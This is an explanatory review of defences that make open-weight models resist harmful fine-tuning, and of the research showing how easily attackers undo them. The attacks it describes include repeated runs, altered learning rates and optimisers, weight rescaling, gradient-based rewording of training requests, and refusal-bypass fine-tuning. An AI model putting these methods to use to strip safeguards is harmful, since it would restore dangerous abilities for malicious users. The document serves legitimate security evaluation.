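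A model trained on filtered data may still acquire the harmful knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred facts that no single training document stated, and ask whether a model could gain dangerous abilities from documents that passed the filter.

A developer could shrink the second part of the gap by also filtering out the rest of virology, then microbiology, then most of biology, but each step would remove knowledge that ordinary users want. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, filtering out medical documents reduced the larger model's performance on biology questions about a third as much as on medical ones.

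## Does the gap stay closed against a stronger attacker?

The gap usually reopens when the attacker does something the developer did not plan for, and a small change is often enough. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups attacked defended models again with different data, training settings or starting weights, and sometimes just by repeating the original attack a few times. Most of the defences lost much of their effect, though some still helped against weak attacks and careless users.

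### Why a defence can overfit

A model has overfitted if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A blocking method can overfit in a similar way, with attackers in place of examples. Let s be the simulated attacker. The developer trains the released weights θ to minimise

M(s(θ, D))

which is the score that this one attacker reaches on the harmful task. The 2023 formula for the gap uses the best score from the whole set of recipes F:

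max_{f∈F} M(f(θ, D))

If s is one of the recipes in F, the result with s is a lower limit on the attacker's best result across F. The developer is reducing that lower limit, but the attacker's best result may not change.

On an ordinary pre-trained model, most sensible recipes work about equally well, so testing any one of them gives a fair estimate of how well the best would do. Blocking can change that. In an invented example, three recipes bring an unblocked model to 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, while a random model reaches 0.62. The developer trains against the first recipe, and the scores fall to 0.63, 0.66 and 0.77. The gap is now 0.01 when measured with the first recipe, but 0.15 for an attacker who tries all three. The developer's loss doesn't favour weights that defeat every recipe over weights that defeat only the first.

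Simulating more attackers would help, but each one adds a fine-tuning run to every update, so developers keep the simulations few and short. Defences that skip the simulation also make limited assumptions about the attack. Zloczower and colleagues found such assumptions in all fifteen methods they surveyed. A method may rely on a small disturbance of the weights or activations, a short simulated run, the features the model has at the time of training, or a link between harmful and harmless learning. The developer also has to commit to a defence first, and the attacker can then study the released weights and choose a fine-tuning recipe to suit them.

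### Running the same attack again

The first thorough retest hardly changed the attack. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined two defences for language models, RepNoise and TAR. Their co-author Peter Henderson had proposed task blocking two years earlier. The team used the models the developers had released and kept to the kind of attack the developers said their defences could resist.

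The original tests of RepNoise presented the harmful examples in a fixed order, so each attack could have only one outcome. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-chat after the same attack. The published scores fell within the wide range of the new ones, so the original result was real but showed only one of many possible outcomes.

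The same thing happened with TAR. The TAR paper had reported that two attacks failed completely on hazardous biology and that a third brought accuracy back to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's accuracy.

An attacker can fine-tune the model several times and keep the best result, so an attack that usually fails on a single run may still succeed. If each run has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Many studies report the average over runs, which can look reassuring even when an attacker who tries repeatedly is likely to succeed.

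The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues repeated them with a widely used training library instead of the developers' own code, keeping the main settings the same. RepNoise then gave no more protection than ordinary safety training. One unreliable attack on TAR succeeded consistently after they changed how the learning rate varied over the run. They traced this to the first few steps, where TAR had made the gradients so large that the attacker's updates probably damaged the model. The change avoided that damage. Fine-tuning on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also brought back much of the hazardous knowledge, although TAR's developers had found some hazardous material in text of that kind.

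Even the format of the questions affected the score. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on hazardous biology, the same as guessing, when the questions came as plain text. It scored over 45% without any fine-tuning when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format the model normally uses. The developers' second version did not have this weakness.

### The attacker's choice of learning rate

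Learning rate is one of the easiest settings to change, and a defence can look strong at one rate and weak at another. Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences at up to five rates each. They counted the steps each model took to exceed 60% on the hazardous-biology questions, stopping at 510. Several of the ten were unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on hazardous text while lowering it on other text. NPO and SimNPO train the model to give hazardous text a low probability, and NPO-SAM does the same while slightly disturbing the weights. The table gives the step count, averaged over three runs, at the lowest rate and at whichever rate took the fewest steps.

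| Defence | Steps at the lowest rate | Steps at the fastest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 300 | 23 |
| RMU | not reached in 510 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not reached in 510 | 30 |
| SimNPO | not reached in 510 | 30 |
| NPO | not reached in 510 | 40 |
| NPO-SAM | not reached in 510 | 43 |
| Gradient difference | not reached in 510 | 50 |
| TAR | not reached in 510 | 66 |
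| Filtered training data | not tested | 126 |

The attacker can choose the rate, and the formula for computing time counts only the route that takes the attacker the least computation. By that standard, nine of the ten defences failed within 20 to 66 steps, although seven appeared to hold when tested only at the lowest rate. The filtered model lasted longer, but it belongs to a weaker family.

The defences did slow the attack. The undefended model needed 10 steps at its fastest rate, and TAR made the attacker take more than six times as many. Part of that difference arose because the undefended model began at 48% and had only 12 points to gain. The extra steps also add little time or expense. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

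The advantage for an attacker with little data is harder to judge from these counts, because Rosati and colleagues stopped each run once it passed 60%. Guessing would score 25%, though, so all ten models ended at least 35 points above chance. Rosati and colleagues also report that optimisers that account for curvature undid the earlier defences very easily.

### Longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues ran the same attack for longer. They applied six defences to each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers. Each run made three passes through the data, and they repeated it at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. They tested every model at 21 points during fine-tuning.

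All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. The data and the objective stayed the same throughout, so these results don't come from tailoring the attack to a particular defence.

There were exceptions. VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness low at every test, but did not do so for the other three models. This method trains the model to refuse under small changes to its weights and focuses on the examples it handles worst. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, which may leave the attacker with a model of little use.

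A developer can respond by simulating longer attacks, and TAR resisted for longer when its developers lengthened the simulation. But the attacker chooses the length of the real attack afterwards, and extra steps take far less compute for the attacker than for a developer who has to simulate them repeatedly. Developers' own tests have tended to stop too early. According to Hossain and colleagues, the review by Casper and colleagues found that developers reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while other researchers measured several hundred for the best defences.

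### Changing the data, the settings or the starting weights

The methods for images had similar trouble. In November 2026, Li and colleagues published retests of IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and condition-number immunization. They first ran an attack on each method like the one in its original study, then changed one part of the attack at a time and kept the rest the same. They tested each method only with changes that made sense for it.

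In the image-generator tests, the attacker fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on twenty pictures in one artist's style, a truly few-shot attack. The table gives the similarity gap ratio averaged over five artists, and a ratio of zero means no protection.

| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| Pictures from another source | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| Wording of the captions | 9.1% | 23.6% |
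| Pixels, at random | 16.3% | 26.3% |
| Pixels, using the blocked model's gradients | 12.6% | 23.5% |
| Pictures, captions and pixels (with gradients) together | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Learning rate | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting weights | 8.1% | 9.6% |

Every change weakened both methods on average. New captions weakened IMMA more than new pictures did, and Li and colleagues found a likely reason in the weights. Blocking had made the layers that read the caption respond 58 to 111 times more strongly to the protected artist's name, compared with 11 to 15 times for other artists' names. Much of the protection was therefore tied to the artist's name rather than to the style the attacker wanted.

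In the last row, the attacker rescaled some of the released weights before fine-tuning. This kept the model's outputs the same but changed how fine-tuning updated the weights. A similar rescaling had sped up relearning in the model trained on filtered data.

The ratios are lower mainly because the attacker did better against the blocked model. When the attacker changed the learning rate, the blocked model's similarity to the artist's work, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.10 with IMMA and 0.13 with CLAMP. The unblocked model's similarity dropped by about 0.01 on average.

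MIMA, which blocks several concepts at once, did worst. Li and colleagues tested it on four groups of two or three artists. Its average ratio was 20.8% against the unchanged attack, 8.2% with different captions and −5.3% with a different learning rate. With the different learning rate, the ratio was negative in all four groups, meaning the attack worked better on the blocked model than on the unblocked one. Part of the drop in the ratio came from the unblocked model, whose similarity fell by 0.02 to 0.04, but the blocked model's similarity rose by more, 0.09 to 0.16.

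These results contradict the original MIMA study less than they may seem to. Zheng and Yeh blocked objects such as parachutes and used a classifier to check whether the objects came back. Li and colleagues blocked styles and measured similarity, and even the unchanged attack produced a ratio of only about 21% there. Styles may be harder to block, and similarity scores cannot fall as far.

Li and colleagues tested condition-number immunization against a stronger attack by switching to an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, which makes a narrow valley in the loss less of an obstacle. On car photographs from the internet, the ratio fell from 35.6% to 10.1%. The blocked model's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 15.6%, and the unblocked model's from 11.7% to 17.3%. On photographs of flowers, where there was little protection to begin with, the ratio fell from 5.6% to 0.9%.

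Different attacks worked on different tasks, so an attacker who can try more than one will keep whichever works. Using the model's gradients to adjust the pixels removed the protection on the flowers and on another collection of car photographs. On the internet car photographs, it only reduced the ratio from 35.6% to 26.6%, so changing the optimiser worked better there.

The mismatch can also arise because the developer may have no real examples of the harmful task. Li and colleagues tested this case by running condition-number immunization on pictures that an image generator made from the class names, while the attacker used real photographs. The ratio was 6.5% on the internet car photographs, compared with 35.6% when the developer also had real ones. On the flowers it was −5.0%. RepNoise had a similar weakness when the attacker's questions came from a different collection.

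Li and colleagues also tried CLAMP on three small language models. After fine-tuning on 238 harmful requests with answers, the blocked models gave harmful answers to 0.6% to 4.8% of new requests, depending on the model and which of two automatic judges scored the answers. When the attacker first used the blocked model's gradients to reword the training requests, the figure rose to between 60% and 82%.

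The first attack was weak, however. Judging by the published ratio, it made even the unblocked version of one model give harmful answers only about 6% of the time. Blocking cut that to 1.2%, a reduction of about 80%, but this is little evidence of what happens when an attack works. Under the stronger attack, the unblocked version gave harmful answers 58% of the time and the blocked version 60%.

CLAMP still had some effect in the retests. For one of the five artists, its ratio was still 24% after the change of learning rate that nearly eliminated its effect for another artist. Standard deviations between runs were up to 12 points, so small differences between the rows of the table may be due to chance. Without a random model for comparison, even CLAMP's 29.5% does not show what share of the few-shot adaptation gap it closed.

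### Developers who expect the change

If overfitting is the problem, a developer might solve it by simulating the exact attack that the attacker will use. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the first, they trained IMMA with five different captions for each artist instead of one. The ratio was 18.8% when the attacker used one of those captions and 8.8% when the attacker used a new kind, about the same as before. This was a fairly weak test of whether a developer can anticipate an attacker's captions, because the five captions didn't vary in the way that mattered. They all included the artist's name, and the attacker's new kind did not.

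The second test was fairer. The attacker used a moderately higher learning rate, and the developer simulated an attacker with exactly that rate.

| | Original rate for both | Higher rate for the attacker only | Higher rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| CLAMP | 29.5% | 20.6% | 14.7% |

Neither method did better when the developer knew the attacker's learning rate, and CLAMP's average was lower than when the developer had guessed wrong. At least with their usual settings, both methods seem too weak to block an attacker who trains at that rate. Overfitting to the learning rate cannot explain the result, because the simulated and actual attackers now used the same one. If the methods are too weak, their strong results at the original rate were partly due to a weak attacker. A developer who also retuned the rest of the method might do better.

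Preparing a model for a specific kind of attack has worked elsewhere. TAR became more resistant to one kind of attack after its developers added it to the simulation. But the attacks that still succeeded on biology used methods or settings that the simulation had left out.

### Searching for the worst case

Retests that change one thing at a time can show that a defence is fragile, but an attacker can change many at once. Tse and colleagues therefore consider it necessary to measure a model's worst-case abilities under hostile fine-tuning before releasing its weights. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make searches for these worst cases routine.

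They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data in various ways, and two fine-tune it on harmless data. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. For each attack on each model, they searched 40 set-ups, with the limit on lost exam score described earlier.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. A kind of fine-tuning that builds in a trick for getting around refusals was the most damaging attack for 14 of the models. Testing the other seven with that attack alone would have understated the risk.

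Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended and released. The undefended original reached 0.88. CRL, which trains a model to keep its activations on harmful and harmless text far apart, reached 0.87. TAR was 0.12 below the original, but it had lost much of its general ability before the attack.

To check whether these results held beyond the released models, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, using the original papers' recommended settings. On the two chat models, four of the defences left the average score across harmful attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

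Larger models were no safer. With only 64 harmful examples and a search through 30 set-ups, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. A random model could not learn to write a usable answer from 64 examples, so nearly all of this harmfulness came from what the models had already learned. Neither large model had a special defence, so these runs don't test whether blocking gets harder with size.

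The search takes the highest of 40 noisy scores, which inflates the result a little for both defended and undefended models. TamperBench also tests only refusals, which are easier to remove than knowledge is to restore, and Hossain and colleagues did not test models trained on filtered data. Resistance to fine-tuning also does not extend to attacks that involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found this when it manipulated the prompts and internal activations of three models, including one with a self-destructing defence.

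### Weak attackers and careless users

Some users remove a model's safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless data can make it more likely to answer harmful requests, and the user may not notice. These users do not search for the most harmful recipe, so the right measure for them is the average result over the recipes that ordinary users choose, not the maximum in the formula for the gap. Qi and colleagues call this average-case safety, as opposed to worst-case security, and Rosati and colleagues make a similar distinction.

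A defence that fails the second test can still be useful in the first. Under TamperBench's two harmless kinds of fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness averaged 0.35, and CRL reduced it to 0.26. Both figures come from the most harmful set-ups in the search, so a typical user would probably see less harm with either model.

Hossain and colleagues also tested two defences against a weaker attacker, because the defences' developers had designed them to resist one. This attacker could train for at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its training data was harmful. This could represent a customer whose data contains some bad examples, or an attacker who has to hide harmful examples from a company that sells fine-tuning. The researchers first found the strongest attack of this kind on each undefended model and tuned the defence's settings against it. They then searched again for attacks on the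 defended model, so that the attacker could adapt to the defence.

Tuned this way, Booster, which trains against a single simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for both defences on every model, with or without tuning.

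The large result on Qwen3-8B suggests that some published defences looked worse than they needed to because nobody had tuned them for the model being tested. The result also depends heavily on the model, so a developer would have to repeat the tuning and the search before making any claim about another model.

Qi and colleagues compare such claims with the ratings on safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating does not apply to longer attacks or better tools. The corresponding claim for Booster would cover Qwen3-8B, 64 steps of fine-tuning and data that is 2% harmful.

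## What does blocking cost the tasks one wants to keep?

Blocking can make a model worse at desired tasks on release and, separately, harder to fine-tune for them afterwards. SpecDef hardly changes a model's answers but stops almost all further training. T-Vaccine's developers judged it by accuracy after fine-tuning, but it left one chatbot barely able to answer exam questions on release.

A developer could close the few-shot adaptation gap at once by releasing random weights. Those weights would give an attacker no advantage on the harmful task, but they would be equally useless for everything else. A gap of zero therefore means little without the two costs beside it. Li and colleagues require a blocked model to keep both its utility and its benign trainability. Ideally, they write, fine-tuning it for a harmless task should work about as well as fine-tuning the original. If θ stands for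 the original weights, θ_b for the blocked ones and M_d for the score on a desired task, the costs are

utility lost = M_d(θ) − M_d(θ_b)

trainability lost = max_f M_d(f(θ, D_n)) − max_f M_d(f(θ_b, D_n))

The second line is also how much blocking shrinks the few-shot adaptation gap on the desired task, because the random model's score cancels out.

### Ability lost before any attack

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with TAR was somewhat less harmful after attack than the undefended model. But before the attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the MMLU-Pro exam, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the drop in harmfulness may therefore reflect lost ability rather than better protection.

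The TAR model lost some marks because of its answer format. In 22% of its answers, it wrote out an option's text instead of the letter that the marking program looks for. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the drop to this, although the score rose by only 6 points, to 24%, when they had a language model regrade the answers. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing scores roughly 10%. Even after regrading, TAR had removed about 60% of the model's lead over guessing. On the easier MMLU, which has four options, TAR's developers had reported a fall from 67.3% to 54.7%, or about 30% of the lead. Some damage may show up only on a harder exam, though the two results may come from different versions of the model.

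Two other defences did worse. T-Vaccine trains a model to behave safely even when something disturbs its internal activations, and CTRL rewrites the training answers to make them safer. When Hossain and colleagues applied them to two Llama-3 models at the recommended settings, MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46% to 7–9%, slightly below chance. Models trained with either defence often copied from the worked examples in the prompt instead of answering the question. Removing the examples did not help, because the T-Vaccine model then refused too many harmless questions and the CTRL model sometimes just repeated the word "assistant". The defences also gave little protection, since average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70 out of 1.

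CTRL's method may not have caused the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data, without the rewriting, produced a model that scored 3% without worked examples, so the data or the training settings were probably responsible. Settings mattered for other defences too. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR to resist a weak attack, and in five of six cases the tuned defence also reduced the model's ability less than the default one did. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss on MMLU-Pro shrank from 14 points to 8.

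SpecDef leaves a model's outputs almost unchanged, so it avoids this kind of loss, but it has other drawbacks for people who only want to run the model. Its compensating layers take up memory. When Rosati and colleagues altered every layer of SmolLM2, the model grew from 360 million weights to 876 million, although their default of five layers would add far less. They also tried attacking the defence with quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, and the model became numerically unstable. Somebody who quantized a SpecDef model to run it on a laptop would presumably have the same problem, and tests at full precision cannot reveal it.

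### Can users still fine-tune the model?

Legitimate users, such as a hospital, cannot adapt a model protected by SpecDef unless they first undo the defence, and any method that let them undo it would also work for an attacker. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later methods might alter only the singular values that matter for particular data.

BECON is meant to be selective from the start, since it flattens the loss only on harmful examples. Nguyen and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B's accuracy on release (the first four rows of the table) and after fine-tuning on the task (the last three).

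| Test | Original model | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| ARC (school science) | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 59.0% | 55.3% |
| SST2 (opinion of a film), fine-tuned | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| AGNEWS (topic of a news story), fine-tuned | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), fine-tuned | 18.2% | 16.0% |

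Blocking lowered the model's score by about four points on both ARC and HellaSwag but by only half a point on MMLU, so MMLU alone would understate the loss. After blocking, fine-tuning worked about as well as before on film reviews, better on news and worse on mathematics.

The drop in mathematics performance may come from safety training rather than from blocking. BECON adds its terms to ordinary safety training, and a model given only the safety training reached 12.2% after fine-tuning on clean mathematics data, compared with 16.0% for BECON. BECON therefore leaves a model less trainable on this task than the original model, but more trainable than safety training alone does. Developers normally give chatbots safety training anyway, so the comparison with the safety-trained model is closer to the effect of blocking itself.

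These results are fairly good evidence that BECON is selective. The harmless fine-tuning ran for 20 passes through the data, which brought the model close to normal accuracy or above it. After 20 passes through purely harmful data, the model was only about half as harmful as it became in longer attacks. But accuracy at the end of a run cannot show whether learning started slowly. The harmless runs also used 1,000 examples, while the users who depend most on pre-training may have only 50.

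The table shows how much of the selectivity of condition-number immunization comes from the terms that protect the desired task. The results are from *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, where the blocked task is guessing the country where a photograph was taken and the desired task is ImageNet classification. The factors show how much the condition number κ changed from the original network. A higher κ should mean slower learning.

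| Network | Training terms | κ, harmful task | κ, ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None (original) | × 1 | × 1 | 68.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Harmful penalty only | × 20.7 | × 20.7 | 62.2% |
| ResNet-18 | All terms | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 65.0% |
| ViT | None (original) | × 1 | × 1 | 81.8% |
| ViT | Harmful penalty only | × 69.3 | × 63.5 | 80.7% |
| ViT | All terms | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 83.2% |

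With the harmful penalty alone, the method slowed both tasks almost equally. Adding the protective terms made ImageNet easier to learn than before, but removed most of the obstacle to learning the harmful task. Simulating an attacker can also slow both tasks. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, a version of IMMA multiplied κ by 4.5 on the harmful task and by 2.8 on the desired one.

The paper defines an immunized model in terms of only one desired task, the pre-training task. ImageNet was therefore both the task protected during training and the task used to measure any loss in performance. A user is more likely to fine-tune the network for a new task, such as sorting X-ray images, and good results on ImageNet do not guarantee that such fine-tuning will still work.

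### When harmful and desired tasks share features

Selectivity has a limit that depends on the data. In the linear theory, the curvature for each task is θᵀKθ, where K describes how widely that task's inputs spread in each direction. Let r be the spread of the harmful inputs in some direction divided by the spread of the desired inputs in the same direction. Whatever θ the developer chooses, the harmful curvature in any direction lies between r_min and r_max times the desired curvature, so

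κ_harmful ≤ (r_max / r_min) · κ_desired

Suppose the harmful data have variances of 4 and 1 along two input directions, and the desired data have variances of 1 and 4. Both tasks start with κ = 4. If the network doubles the first input, κ rises to 16 for the harmful task and falls to 1, the lowest possible value, for the desired one. Scaling the first input further raises κ for both tasks. Multiplying it by 10, for example, gives a harmful κ of 400 and a desired κ of 25. The harmful κ is never more than 16 times the desired κ. If both sets of data had variances of 4 and 1, the two values of κ would always be equal, and any slowdown would affect both tasks equally.

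In the test by Henderson and colleagues, MLAC blocked one of the two biography tasks and kept the other, even though the tasks share the same inputs and so have equal spreads. MLAC could use the labels of both tasks, and its network was not linear.

A deep network gives the developer more freedom, but a similar difficulty remains. When an attacker attaches a new output layer W, the gradient for the rest of the network from one example x is

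J(x)ᵀ Wᵀ (ŷ − y)

J(x) describes how the features of x change when the weights change, and ŷ − y is the prediction error. The attacker supplies W and the labels, so the developer can influence this gradient mainly through J. Making J small for the features that the harmful task needs will slow learning on that task and on every other task that needs the same features. For example, a biography's mention of nursing is evidence about both profession and gender.

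Harmful and useful tasks overlap more in the dangerous subjects that worry developers most. Someone who wants to repair a security flaw must first find it and understand how an intruder could use it, which is also most of what the intruder has to learn. Knowing how a virus enters cells helps with both designing a vaccine and making the virus more dangerous. If a developer blocks only the final, clearly harmful step, the attacker may have little left to learn, but blocking the earlier steps takes them away from defenders too.

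The harmless tasks in the BECON experiment involved film reviews, news stories and school mathematics. These have little in common with answers to malicious questions, so they should be among the easiest abilities to preserve. They do not test whether blocking a harmful task also impairs useful tasks that resemble it. A developer who blocks cyberattacks would learn more by checking whether the model can still be fine-tuned to repair insecure code.

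### Does blocking spread to other tasks?

Developers want protection to extend to harmful examples they did not have. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on mathematics data in which one-tenth of the examples were harmful ones from an unfamiliar collection. With ordinary safety training, 11.3% of the fine-tuned model's answers to malicious questions were harmful, and BECON cut this to 2.5%, a reduction of 78%. When the harmful examples came from the same source as BECON's training data, the share fell from 15.6% to 2.2%, a reduction of 86%. The protection therefore carried over quite well, though this was a mild attack in which a company controlled the fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues warn that protection may weaken when the harmful behaviour is very different from the examples used in blocking, and RepNoise failed against questions from another collection.

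Blocking one task can also make a model worse at others. In the image studies, blocking recognition of blond hair made brown hair harder to recognise, and IMMA made generators worse at drawing objects that nobody had tried to block. T-Vaccine's refusals of harmless questions may be a similar effect in a chatbot.

No study described here tests a single blocked model on tasks increasingly similar to the harmful one to measure how far the slowdown spreads to both harmful and harmless tasks. Such a test could show whether a method distinguishes harmful tasks from harmless ones or slows learning of anything that resembles its training examples. If it slows anything similar, broader protection against unforeseen misuse would also mean more damage to similar harmless tasks.

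## What is blocking worth when other models can be had?

Blocking one model does little good if an attacker can use another open-weight model that works almost as well. It helps more when no other available model has the harmful ability, or when the danger comes from users who would do harm only by accident.

Henderson and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 about access controls, not about their own method. They pointed out that restricting access works only if every developer able to train a similarly capable model also restricts it, because malicious actors can use any such model that is released openly. Blocking has the same limitation. The random baseline measures what an attacker gains from one set of released weights, but an attacker choosing among models will look for the one that takes the least effort to adapt to the harmful task.

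### What switching saves the attacker

Suppose that labelled examples of a harmful task cost $5 each and that the attacker has no other expenses. All the figures are invented.

| Starting point | Examples needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model without blocking | 50 | $250 |
| The same model, blocked | 2,000 | $10,000 |
| Random weights | 2,200 | $11,000 |
| A rival open-weight model | 60 | $300 |

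Starting from the unblocked model instead of random weights saves the attacker 2,150 examples, while starting from the blocked one saves only 200, so blocking removes 91% of the advantage. But because the attacker can use the rival model for $300, blocking raises the cost of the cheapest route by only $50, from $250 to $300. Without the rival, that cost would rise to $10,000.

Let C_u, C_b, C_r and C_a be the costs of using the unblocked model, the blocked model, random weights and the best alternative. Then

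added cost = min(C_b, C_r, C_a) − min(C_u, C_r, C_a)

Once the blocked model needs more examples than the rival, strengthening the defence adds nothing. In the example, a weak defence that raised the requirement from 50 examples to 60 would be worth as much as the strong one. If the rival needed only 40 examples, blocking would be worth nothing, because the attacker would have chosen the rival anyway.

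Real alternatives also differ in how much hardware they need. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the open-weight model Inkling needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory in its standard format, or 600 gigabytes in a compressed one, so someone with a single workstation could not use it in place of a small model. A model that can never reach the performance the attacker needs is not a substitute either, whatever resources the attacker has.

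An attacker could also use a closed model, if they can jailbreak it or split a harmful request into parts that look innocent. They could also use an older, unblocked model from the same developer.

### How good are the substitutes?

Substitute models have good general ability and are improving quickly. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. By July 2026, it scored 24 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. Inkling scored 41, and the best Chinese open models scored higher still. By then, even a perfect block on gpt-oss-120b would have been little obstacle to anyone with the hardware for a newer model, at least on tasks that depend mainly on general ability.

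Some competing models also have weaker safeguards. The Inkling model card includes results from FORTRESS, a test that uses adversarial prompts to seek dangerous help, where higher scores are safer. Inkling scored 78.0%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 36.0%. DeepSeek's model was also slightly better than Inkling at graduate-level science questions. Someone refused by Inkling might therefore get an answer from an equally capable model without any fine-tuning.

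### When blocking still matters

Blocking is worth most on the best open model available. In July 2026 that may have been Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of its release, Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's most advanced offering on a well-known coding leaderboard. If a model like this has a harmful ability that no other open model can easily learn, an attacker who finds that ability blocked has no easy substitute. "Best" here means best at the harmful task, and a model that is mediocre in general may still be the best at it.

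Such a lead doesn't last, so the block mainly delays attacks. A delay of a few months could still help if defenders use it to repair the software that the next unblocked model will be able to attack.

The developers with the most to protect often don't release the weights of their best models. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but not the more advanced Muse Wonder. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Blocking might still be worthwhile for a closed model in case somebody steals it. Since the best open models are some months behind, the stolen model would have some abilities that no open model has.

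Blocking may also stop people who don't know how to get round a defence or fine-tune a rival model, but this benefit is limited because one skilled person can do the work and share the result. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals have appeared since its release, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *can open weight models ever be safe*. A person who only wants a chatbot that doesn't refuse can therefore download one for free. Blocking is more useful against a specialised ability that nobody has yet trained into a model and shared, though Casper and colleagues cite research that has already found open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

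The objection that other models are available hardly applies to accidents, since a firm that unknowingly weakens its model's safeguards isn't looking for a more dangerous model. A defence that survives ordinary fine-tuning would help such a firm however many unprotected models exist. It would not help a firm that downloads a copy somebody else has already tampered with. To detect such tampering, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

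### If several developers block

The value of a block also depends on what other developers do. If the rival model's developer could raise the number of examples needed to teach it the harmful task from 60 to 1,500, those examples would cost the attacker $7,500.

| Who blocks | Attacker's cheapest route | Cost added |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $250 | – |
| First developer only | $300 | $50 |
| Rival's developer only | $250 | $0 |
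| Both | $7,500 | $7,250 |

If only one developer blocks, it achieves little, but if both do, the attack becomes thirty times as expensive. A third developer with a comparable unblocked model could undo nearly all of this. Each developer also bears the full loss of utility and trainability from its own block, and may lose customers to one that doesn't block. Developers might therefore want everyone to block and still not do so themselves.

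An agreement would have to be international. The day after Kimi K3 came out, China's president, Xi Jinping, urged an AI conference to encourage open source. CBS News reported that more than 70 companies in the United States, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter that month asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, though they acknowledged that open models carry real risks. Blocking is compatible with both positions because the weights stay public.

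Even if every developer started blocking tomorrow, people would still have the unblocked models already on their computers. Blocking could therefore limit access only to abilities that those models lack and cannot easily learn.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that supporters of open weights argue bad actors will get these models regardless, so restrictions mostly hurt everyone else. This is largely right for a single developer with many equal rivals. But if every developer acts on the same argument, none of them will block anything.

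### Testing the worst case before release

Developers already take substitutes into account when they decide whether to release weights. They look at marginal risk, which Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes as the risk a model adds to what is already within reach. In the notation of the 2023 formula, this replaces the random model with the best of the other models, θ_j, that an attacker could get:

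A(θ) = max_f M(f(θ, D)) − max_j max_f M(f(θ_j, D))

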